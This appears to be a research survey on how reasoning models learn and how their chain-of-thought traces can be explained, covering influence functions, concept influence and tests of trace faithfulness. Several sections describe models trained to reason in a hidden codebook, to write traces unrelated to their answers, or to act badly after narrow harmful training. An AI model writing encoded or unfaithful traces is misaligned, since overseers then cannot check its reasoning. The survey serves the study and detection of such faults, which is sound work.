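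A top example without the property is not necessarily a mistake. Many of the top examples for "The boy hurt himself" had a related structure, such as "The boy hurt his knee", which could teach a model that "his" goes with "boy". Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study by William Dai and colleagues in which removing influential sentences that lacked the target pattern lowered accuracy more than removing random ones. The results for facts are less reassuring, since 66% of the top sentences in the Wikipedia model named only one of the two things in the fact, for instance Paris but not France. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23", which the researchers attribute to a way of rescaling gradients that favours short texts.

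These results weaken one step in the argument about procedural knowledge. Ruis and colleagues read the top documents, saw that many showed a method, and inferred that the model had learned that method from them. But a page about slopes might also score highly because it uses words such as "slope" and "points", just as a page about Paris can score highly for a fact about France. The contrast between facts and mathematics is more secure, because the same scoring method found answers to the factual questions and hardly any to the mathematical ones, though the problem of scoring whole responses still applies.

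The test by Sindlinger and colleagues doesn't show how often such errors occur in larger models. Their largest model was a GPT-2 medium, with roughly 350 million parameters. They trained each model on at most 5.6 billion tokens and only once, although influence scores can change with the random order of the data. Earlier research suggests that the top examples for larger models relate to the output more abstractly, which could make them more informative or just harder to check. Most importantly for reasoning models, the test covered grammar and facts but no multi-step tasks.

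To test the procedural claim in the same way, researchers could remove the documents that show how to calculate a slope and train again. If the claim is right, the model should get worse at slopes while still subtracting and dividing normally. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports an experiment that adds data instead. Training a model first on strings of balanced brackets raised its accuracy at finding a detail in a long text from 10% to 98%. This is direct evidence that abstract data can build a skill, but it doesn't show that models learn mathematics from worked solutions on the web, because "procedural" here means that a simple algorithm generated the data.

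### Traces as training examples

Influence functions suit distillation better than pretraining because a distillation dataset is small enough to score in full. In *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 17,000 problems with traces written by DeepSeek's R1. They estimated how much each example raised the average log-probability of correct answers.

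Hard mathematics problems had the most influence on mathematics and also helped with programming. Easy programming problems influenced programming more than hard ones did. The researchers tested this by replacing easy mathematics problems with hard ones and hard programming problems with easy ones, then retraining. They also tried the reverse.

| Training data for the 7B model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
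| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 10.0% | 6.7% | 77.2% | 33.8% |
| Harder mathematics, easier programming | 20.0% | 16.7% | 78.2% | 35.3% |
| Easier mathematics, harder programming | 13.0% | 10.0% | 76.4% | 30.0% |

Retraining is the right kind of test, but the differences are small. Each AIME set has 30 problems, so the doubled score on AIME 2024 means three more correct answers. The opposite change also beat the original data on both AIME sets, which the theory doesn't predict. With a 14B model, each change raised the AIME 2025 score by ten points. The programming result for the 7B model fits the theory best, since the two changes moved the score in opposite directions.

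Kou and colleagues also scored single sentences, by deleting a sentence from a trace and calculating the influence again:

influence of sentence = influence of trace − influence of trace without it

R1 sometimes found the right answer and then looked for another approach. In the researchers' example, the passages where it did this had a positive influence on both mathematics and programming. When the researchers cut all such passages from the training data and trained again, accuracy fell from 77.2% to 73.8% on MATH500 and from 33.8% to 32.0% on LiveCodeBench. The cut traces were also shorter, so the new model had less text to learn from. Even so, the result suggests that a passage can be useful for training even if it didn't help produce the answer in its own trace. Evidence that a sentence is redundant in one run therefore doesn't show that developers should remove it from training data.

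A trace's loss is the sum of the losses on its tokens, so its influence can also be divided among them. In the most influential mathematics traces, the highest-scoring tokens included "Wait", "However", "Therefore" and the opening "Okay, so I". In programming traces, they were mostly headings and code syntax. This fits the idea from Venhoff and colleagues' early work that reasoning training teaches a model when to use skills such as backtracking. But a token that the model already predicts with near certainty has a gradient close to zero, so this method tends to give higher scores to tokens where several continuations are plausible, whether or not those tokens are important. The score for "Wait" also includes only what the model learns from predicting that word, not what it learns from predicting the text after it.

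### Influence on a concept

Some of these problems arise because the query is one particular piece of text, which contains much besides the behaviour a researcher wants to explain. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the gradient of the loss on that text with the gradient of an internal concept. If v is a direction in the activations and a(x) is the activation on a test input x, the influence of a training example z is

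∇(v · a(x))ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

The formula estimates how much an example pushes the model's activations along the chosen direction.

The researchers tested concept influence on four datasets that were half normal and half harmful, with harmful examples such as bad medical advice or insecure code. Training on such narrow data can make a model behave badly in general. They ranked the examples using a direction associated with an "evil" character, removed some and trained again. Concept influence separated harmful from harmless data better than ordinary influence functions did on all four datasets. In one test, the model had written a violent reply about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. Ordinary influence functions traced the reply to data about legal terms and tax relief, while concept influence traced it to data about oppression and crime.

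A faster version skips gradients and only measures how closely each example's activations align with the direction. It processed 1,000 examples in 57 seconds instead of 1,170 seconds, and it worked best on a real dataset of conversations. But it sometimes failed completely when the harmful data didn't resemble the test, such as when mistakes in school mathematics affected a model's general character.

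The same approach could identify which training traces led a model to learn backtracking, using a direction like the one Ward and colleagues found. Kowal and colleagues studied only character traits, so nobody yet knows how well the approach would work for backtracking. The results would also depend on the direction used, since examples that strengthened it might not change how often the model backtracks.

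### Methods that rank examples differently

Researchers could trust each method more if several pointed to the same examples. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven language models and five tasks, including mathematics and programming. The methods used gradients, the model's own activations, similarity as measured by a separate model, or shared words. Methods that used the same kind of information partly agreed, but the rankings of training examples were mostly unrelated between methods that used different kinds. This pattern hardly changed from model to model.

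They suggest that methods with poorly correlated rankings may still agree about which of two examples matters more. To test this, they trained a simple classifier for each query to predict one method's choices from another's scores. Ordinary gradient similarity and influence functions did well on this test, although their rankings had almost no correlation on average. However, the classifier can learn a negative weight, so two methods that always disagree would also pass. The two methods' rankings may therefore match for some queries and be reversed for others, which would bring the average correlation close to zero.

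Methods for identifying influential training examples measure different things, so disagreement between them doesn't show which is wrong. A training example can resemble the model's output without being the reason the model wrote it. A list of "the most influential examples" is therefore specific to the method that produced it, and only retraining the model without those examples can show whether removing them changes the behaviour.

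### When no single example matters

Removing one example can also be the wrong experiment. Takanami and Pehlevan (2026) show this with a toy model in *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* Each task is to find the D numbers that relate some inputs to some outputs. The "trace" is a series of K steps in which a standard algorithm improves its estimate of those numbers, and a very simple attention model learns to produce each step from the one before. They then ask whether the model can continue correctly for more steps than it saw in training.

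With M tasks and enough worked data in each, the model learns the exact procedure when

M · (K − 1) > D

This is because the model has D² parameters to learn, and each useful step supplies D equations. If D is 100, the model needs more than 25 tasks with five steps each, or more than 10 tasks with eleven steps each. If each task has fewer than D data points, the model needs more tasks or more steps per task.

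Training examples can be responsible for a skill as a group even when no single example is. Suppose a model learns a procedure from 40 five-step tasks. Removing any one task leaves more than enough to learn the procedure, so each task has an influence of zero, but removing 20 would leave the model unable to learn it. If a reasoning model learns to divide or to check its work from thousands of similar documents, we should expect each document to have low influence, and we can infer little from that about how important the documents are as a group.

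The effect of an example can also depend on how many others are in the training data. When each task has too little data, adding traces at first makes the toy model worse over long runs. With very few traces, its errors add up from step to step. With more, it learns a faulty rule that multiplies the errors, and it learns the right rule only when given more still. The same trace could therefore harm a model trained on a small dataset but help one trained on a large dataset. Takanami and Pehlevan found a similar pattern in slightly more complex attention models, but all the models worked on this one kind of problem, with numbers instead of words.

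### When the model writes its own training data

Influence functions assume a fixed list of training examples. Reinforcement learning has no such list, because the model writes the traces it learns from. Removing one problem early in training changes the next update, which changes the traces the model writes for later problems and the updates that follow. Setting ε to −1/n in the formula removes one example but leaves the others unchanged, so it misses this effect.

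It is also unclear whether an example should be a problem, one of the traces written for it, or the rule that awards the reward. Traces for the same problem aren't independent either, because removing one changes the weight of the others. In the earlier example from DeepSeek-AI's recipe, with 4 correct outputs out of 16, deleting one correct output changes the advantage of the other three correct outputs from +1.73 to +2.00 and that of the twelve wrong ones from −0.58 to −0.50.

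The order of training matters too. Suppose the model can't learn from problem B until practice on problem A has allowed it to solve B once. Removing either problem would then eliminate the improvement from B, so adding the two effects would count that improvement twice.

Developers could save every trace, reward and intermediate version of the model, and estimate the direct effect of each update. For ordinary training, one existing method adds up, over all the steps t at which the model trained on example z,

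learning rate(t) × ∇L(q, t) · ∇L(z, t)

For reinforcement learning, each term would also need to include the trace's advantage. The sum would show which updates pushed the model towards an output, but not how those updates changed later traces.

Researchers can include the indirect effects by retraining the model without a whole group of problems, but they need to repeat each version several times because reinforcement learning is random enough that two runs on the same problems can produce different models. Gandhi and colleagues also changed the data by group in their Countdown experiments, varying the examples that a model imitated before reinforcement learning. This identified the kind of example that mattered without scoring individual examples.

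## What makes an explanation reliable

An explanation becomes more credible each time it passes a test it could have failed. One such test is retraining the model without certain examples, but this takes too much compute for most questions about a single answer. Other tests need less compute, and each rules out a different kind of mistake.

### Tests that an explanation can fail

Suppose a researcher claims that a certain direction in a model's activations makes it recheck its arithmetic. The researcher could test this in seven ways:

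- Prediction of new cases: use the direction to predict which unseen problems the model will recheck. Success means that the explanation does more than fit the examples that suggested it.
- Intervention: suppress the direction and see whether rechecking becomes rarer. If it does, the link is more than a correlation.
- Agreement between methods: look for the same result with a method that relies on different assumptions, such as resampling the text. Agreement makes it less likely that a flaw in one method produced the result.
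- Reconstruction: try to produce the behaviour from the proposed parts alone, as Venhoff and colleagues did when they steered a base model. Success shows that the parts are sufficient, although the original model may work differently.
- Comparison with baselines: repeat the analysis with a random direction, a network with random weights or a classifier that reads only the text. If these do as well, the result says nothing special about the direction.
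- Stability: repeat the analysis with new samples and new random seeds, which rules out luck.
- Recovery of a known truth: apply the method to a model whose mechanism the researcher already knows. This rules out methods that give a convincing answer whatever the mechanism is.

Researchers can apply the first test to written reasoning too. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes changing the factors that a trace presents as decisive and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as the trace implies. For example, if a model rejects a job candidate and its trace gives overqualification as the reason, the model should accept the same candidate with fewer qualifications, and changing the candidate's name should have no effect. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), Hase and Potts have turned this test into a training method by rewarding traces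 that help a simulator predict the model's behaviour on altered prompts. A model trained this way may write more useful traces, but passing the same test afterwards is weaker evidence that its traces describe how it works.

A reconstruction is more convincing if the researcher also shows that the omitted parts don't matter. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) removed features that were active both when a model answered directly and when it reasoned in writing. Features that were active only during written reasoning had no additional effect.

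Agreement between methods is most informative when the methods could fail in different ways. Two probes trained on the same labels will share any mistakes in those labels. Zaman and Srivastava similarly advise against relying on hint tests alone, and recommend adding experiments that corrupt the trace or separate its effect from the prompt's.

### Models trained to reason badly

Researchers can't look up the true cause of a reasoning model's answer, but they can build a model whose reasoning is faulty in a known way. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King et al., 2026) does this with OLMo-3-7B-Think on three tasks: making a string of 0s and 1s alternate in as few swaps as possible, calculating dates, and finding the largest connected group of 1s in a grid. Another small model got at most 18% of these problems right without written reasoning and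 at least 92.5% with it, so the tasks normally require written reasoning.

For each task, the researchers trained four versions of OLMo on 5,000 examples each:

- The healthy version learned from ordinary traces that led to the right answer.
- The post-hoc version learned from the same traces, but the prompt had already given the answer.
- The encoded version learned from traces in which a fixed codebook had replaced the numerals and key terms with other words.
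- The internalised version learned to write a trace about a different task and then give the right answer to the original question.

They then altered each model's traces and measured the probability of its original answer before (p) and after (p′). Their "necessity" measure removes the trace, and "substantivity" replaces it with an equally long trace about something else. Both use the formula

score = (ln p − ln p′) / −(ln p + ln p′)

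"Paraphrasability" rewords the trace and reverses the sign, so a negative score means that the model depended on the exact wording. The researchers expected these results:

| Version | Necessity | Paraphrasability | Substantivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Healthy | Positive | Near zero | Positive |
| Encoded | Positive | Negative | Positive |
| Internalised | Positive | Near zero | Near zero |
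| Post-hoc | Near zero | No prediction | No prediction |

As training progressed, the measure designed for each fault generally moved in the expected direction on all three tasks. The signal for encoded reasoning was clearest early in training and later weakened on the grid task. It was also hard to train the encoded and internalised versions without losing accuracy.

Because of how the formula scales the scores, necessity can be high even when the model hardly needed the trace. If removing the trace lowers the probability of the answer from 90% to 10%, necessity is 0.91. If it lowers the probability only from 99% to 90%, necessity is still 0.83.

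More seriously, the prompts helped to produce the faults during the test. When Liu and colleagues removed the post-hoc model's trace, the prompt still contained the correct answer, so any model able to copy it would have scored near zero on necessity, even without the special training. Similarly, the encoded model's prompt included its codebook, and the internalised model's prompt included an instruction to write about another task. The experiment therefore shows that the measures respond to these conditions, but not that they can detect a habit that a model learned in training. Running the trained models on plain questions would test that.

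The internalised model may not have been reasoning internally either. Substantivity uses the model's answer whether it is right or wrong, so a model that ignores its trace and guesses would also score near zero.

### Whether trained-in faults resemble natural ones

A natural fault can go undetected by all three measures. Macar and colleagues found, for example, that a professor's hint can change an answer gradually through the written reasoning. If the model needs the resulting trace to reach its answer, removing the trace or replacing it with an irrelevant one will lower the answer's probability, while rewording it will have little effect. The scores would match those of the healthy model, even though the trace never mentions the professor. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a model without their three faults may still write unfaithful traces.

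The trained-in faults are also extreme, because the whole trace is either in code or about the wrong subject. In ordinary traces, a model might work out one step in writing and recall the next.

In *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026) tested existing measures of faithfulness without training faults into models. They designed tasks whose output reveals which intermediate steps the model must have carried out, just as a model that gives the answer hidden in one of METR's hard riddles must have solved the riddle. They used these tasks to label 3,066 traces from 10 models as faithful or unfaithful. Most of the measures performed close to chance, and they did worse on longer traces. The best AUC was 0.70 for whole traces and 0.59 for single steps, where guessing would give 0.5.

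Measures of faithfulness do better on some constructed tests. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) edited facts stored in models to create pairs of faithful and unfaithful explanations, then counted how often each measure scored the faithful one higher. For instance, if a model says that Rihanna isn't a researcher because it has stored that she is a singer, an explanation that gives her another occupation is unfaithful. Replacing the explanation with filler tokens was the best measure overall, but performance varied between tasks and models.

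Other comparisons suggest that unfaithful reasoning is hardest to detect where detection matters most. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen et al., 2026) compared eleven methods of detecting unfaithful traces and found detection harder for more advanced models and for subjects that rely on knowledge. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports that detection based on such measures fails when models answer incorrectly.

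All these tests are limited in scope because, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out, each definition of the truth applies only to particular tasks and constructions. Tests with trained-in faults are still useful for rejecting measures, because a measure that can't detect reasoning written entirely in code is unlikely to detect anything subtler. But passing such a test is much weaker evidence that a measure will work on an ordinary model.

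### Several mechanisms for one behaviour

Even a method that passes its own tests may yield more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so it was small enough to examine completely. A network could compute XOR as "at least one input, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

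The researchers first looked for parts of the network that could do the task alone, and found 85. They had an average of about 536 interpretations each in which their neurons acted as logic gates. The researchers then started from two possible algorithms and looked for neurons that matched the steps. They found 159 matches, including some for both algorithms, in which changing a step always had the same effect as changing the matching neurons. Two different algorithms therefore passed a demanding intervention test on the same network.

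Because the network has only six hidden neurons, the 85 parts must overlap heavily and aren't 85 separate explanations. But widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of interpretations from 38 to 910,000.

Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a smaller example that shows why. Suppose that two neurons, A and B, both copy an input X, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. An explanation that mentions only A and one that mentions only B both reproduce the behaviour, and they are equally simple. Setting A to 1 when X is 0 changes the output, which rules out the explanation that mentions only B. The same experiment on B rules out the other. Together, these interventions show that both neurons matter. In a large network, however, nobody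 knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations.

Others reply that an explanation doesn't need to be unique. If two explanations both predict when a model will recheck a calculation and both let developers control when it does, either may be good enough, as long as they agree about the cases that matter. But two explanations that fit every test so far can still make opposite predictions about a new situation, such as an attempt to deceive a user.

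It is also uncertain how far the result applies to language models. Méloux and colleagues found fewer interpretations when a network had to learn several tasks at once, and language models learn very many. But they also found 3,209 working subnetworks in just the last layers of a larger network that recognised handwritten digits. Researchers should therefore report every explanation that fits.

### Convincing structure in random networks

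In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found "activity" that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. They had tested so many points in the brain that some matched by chance, and a standard correction removed the effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem, because probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal methods have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

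The paper proposes running the same analysis on many randomized copies of the network and calculating

p-value = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (number of random networks + 1)

If none of 100 random networks matches the trained one, the p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

The researchers applied this test to probes that used BERT's activations to predict whether a film review was positive. Probes on every layer of the trained network did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on random networks. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only probes on the middle layers passed the test. In a small language model, probes on the later layers predicted the locations of places clearly better than probes on copies with random layers, though much of the information was already present in the lists of numbers that represent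 the place names.

Failing this test doesn't mean the information is absent. A random network still receives the words of a review, and a probe can learn from them that "awful" is negative. The comparison separates what the network has computed from what was already in its input. Zhang and colleagues used a random network as a similar control.

A random network can't write a trace, so the best baseline for claims about traces is usually something else. For example, Bogdan and colleagues found that the attention heads they call receiver heads tend to focus on the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60. The correlation for randomly chosen heads was already 0.45, so only the difference between the two is evidence that receiver heads are special.

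### Tools that change what they measure

Interventions can also mislead, because a model may react to the change itself. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, Brown University, 2026) studied this by having gpt-oss-20b add three-digit numbers. A typical trace for 111 + 435 includes "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546". The researchers made 256 such traces in a fixed format and changed one number at a time. If they changed the second 511 to 611, a model that relied on that number would write 641 next.

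On average, the next number followed the change only 39.3% of the time, but this may not mean that the model mostly ignores its written steps. When allowed to continue freely, it pointed out and corrected the error in 44 of 60 sampled cases. In another 14 it reached the right answer by cancelling the error or ignoring it, and in two it carried the error through to the end.

Kang and colleagues then tested whether the edit had changed how the model read its trace. For the step "511 + 30 = 541", they replaced the model's attention patterns with ones recorded from other, unedited additions. The share of answers that followed the changed number rose from 21.1% to 73.3%. With patterns from edited additions, the share was 14.7%, so freezing the attention did not by itself cause the rise. This is good evidence that the model normally relies on the number in the trace and uses other information after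 an edit.

A contradiction in the text may be enough to explain the switch. The trace contains 511 twice, and the edit changed only one copy. When the researchers changed both copies, the next number changed to match every time. Similarly, at the end of the trace, changing only the last statement of the sum never changed the answer, but changing the last two changed it 99.2% of the time. The model seems to have used the written numbers when they agreed and relied on something else when they didn't.

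These results make the problem more manageable than the study's title suggests. Researchers can edit every copy of a number, check whether attention shifts after an edit, or use on-policy replacements, which are less likely to look like mistakes. But a small effect from changing a single number is poor evidence that the model didn't use it. The study covered only simple sums, which the model may have been able to do without a reasoning trace, so the effect could be much larger or smaller on harder problems.

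### How people read traces

Readers' impressions of which step led to which are a poor substitute for these tests. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) showed 80 people with university degrees the traces that two reasoning models had written for simple school mathematics problems. Each of the 50 questions marked a target sentence and four earlier sentences, and participants had to choose which of the four, if removed, would make the model write something different from the target.

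Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. Neither experience with AI nor time spent on a question made a measurable difference. On half of the questions, at least 50% of the participants chose the same option, but that option was correct only about 40% of the time. Participants scored 37.8% on traces from R1 and 20.9%, which is below chance, on traces from Qwen3-32B.

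The test measures whether participants can predict the effect of deleting a sentence. In one question, the problem said that James runs 60 metres in each sprint, and the target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct option was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model wrote about what to find first. Another option repeated the details of the problem, but removing it changed nothing, probably because the model could still read those details in the problem. A participant who chose that option had correctly seen where the information appeared, but hadn't predicted the effect of deleting it.

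The study is therefore strong evidence that people can't guess the results of deletion experiments, and weaker evidence that they misunderstand the argument in a trace. It still matters for explanations in which one sentence causes another, because those are claims about what would have happened without the first sentence. It is also a reason to be cautious about benchmarks in which people label traces as faithful or unfaithful.

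### An audit of one claim

A reader of the trace about 66666 might say that the model answered 19 because it doubted its first answer of 20 binary digits. The doubt appears in sentence 12, where the model proposes checking for a leading zero and converting the number. More precisely, the claim is that writing this sentence made the model more likely to answer 19. The table shows how each test could refute that claim.

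| Test | Data needed | Result that would count against the claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction of new cases | Traces with and without doubt on other base-16 numbers | Doubt doesn't improve accuracy when the first digit is between 1 and 7 |
| Intervention | Rollouts with sentence 12, and rollouts in which the model writes something there without doubt | The model answers 19 equally often in both |
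| Agreement between methods | The effect on later sentences of blocking attention to sentence 12 | Blocking a nearby sentence has just as much effect on the sentence that reaches 19 |
| Reconstruction | Rollouts from a shortened trace with only the first count of 20 and the doubt | The model still answers 20 |
| Comparison with baselines | Rollouts after a pause or a doubt about something irrelevant | These raise the rate of 19 by as much |
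| Stability | New rollouts with different random seeds | The effect disappears or reverses |
| Recovery of a known truth | One model trained to recalculate only after expressing doubt, and another trained to recalculate regardless | The method gives both models the same score, which would discredit the method and leave the claim untested |

Resampling is the strongest of these tests for a single trace. The text before sentence 12 stays the same and the model randomly samples what comes next, much as a medical trial randomly assigns patients to treatments. A difference in the answers can't come from anything earlier in the trace.

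Bogdan and colleagues' results don't favour the claim about doubt, because accuracy didn't jump until sentence 13, which proposes the conversion to decimal. Attention suppression does link sentence 12 to the sentence that reaches 19, but sentence 12 also mentions converting the number. Separating the effects of the doubt and the plan would require replacements for sentence 12 that contain only one of them.

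The number of rollouts limits how small an effect such a comparison can detect. With 100 rollouts on each side and an answer that appears about half the time, a difference of less than about 14 percentage points could easily be chance. If only 20 of the replacements lack the doubt, the margin grows to about 24 points. Testing every sentence in a trace also produces false positives, as in the dead salmon study. In a trace of 144 sentences, a test with a 5% error rate would flag about seven even if none had any effect.

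A better-supported claim is that the proposal in sentence 13 made the answer 19 more likely, because that sentence has the highest counterfactual importance in the trace. This claim covers only one trace on one question.

Testing on new numbers would show whether doubt has a more general role. The base-16 number 36666 has 18 binary digits, so counting four for each base-16 digit gives 20, which is wrong, as it is for 66666. For 86666, 20 is correct. If doubt helps because it leads the model to check, it should raise accuracy on 36666 and leave the answer to 86666 unchanged. If doubt lowers the answer for both numbers, the model has only learned to avoid answering 20.
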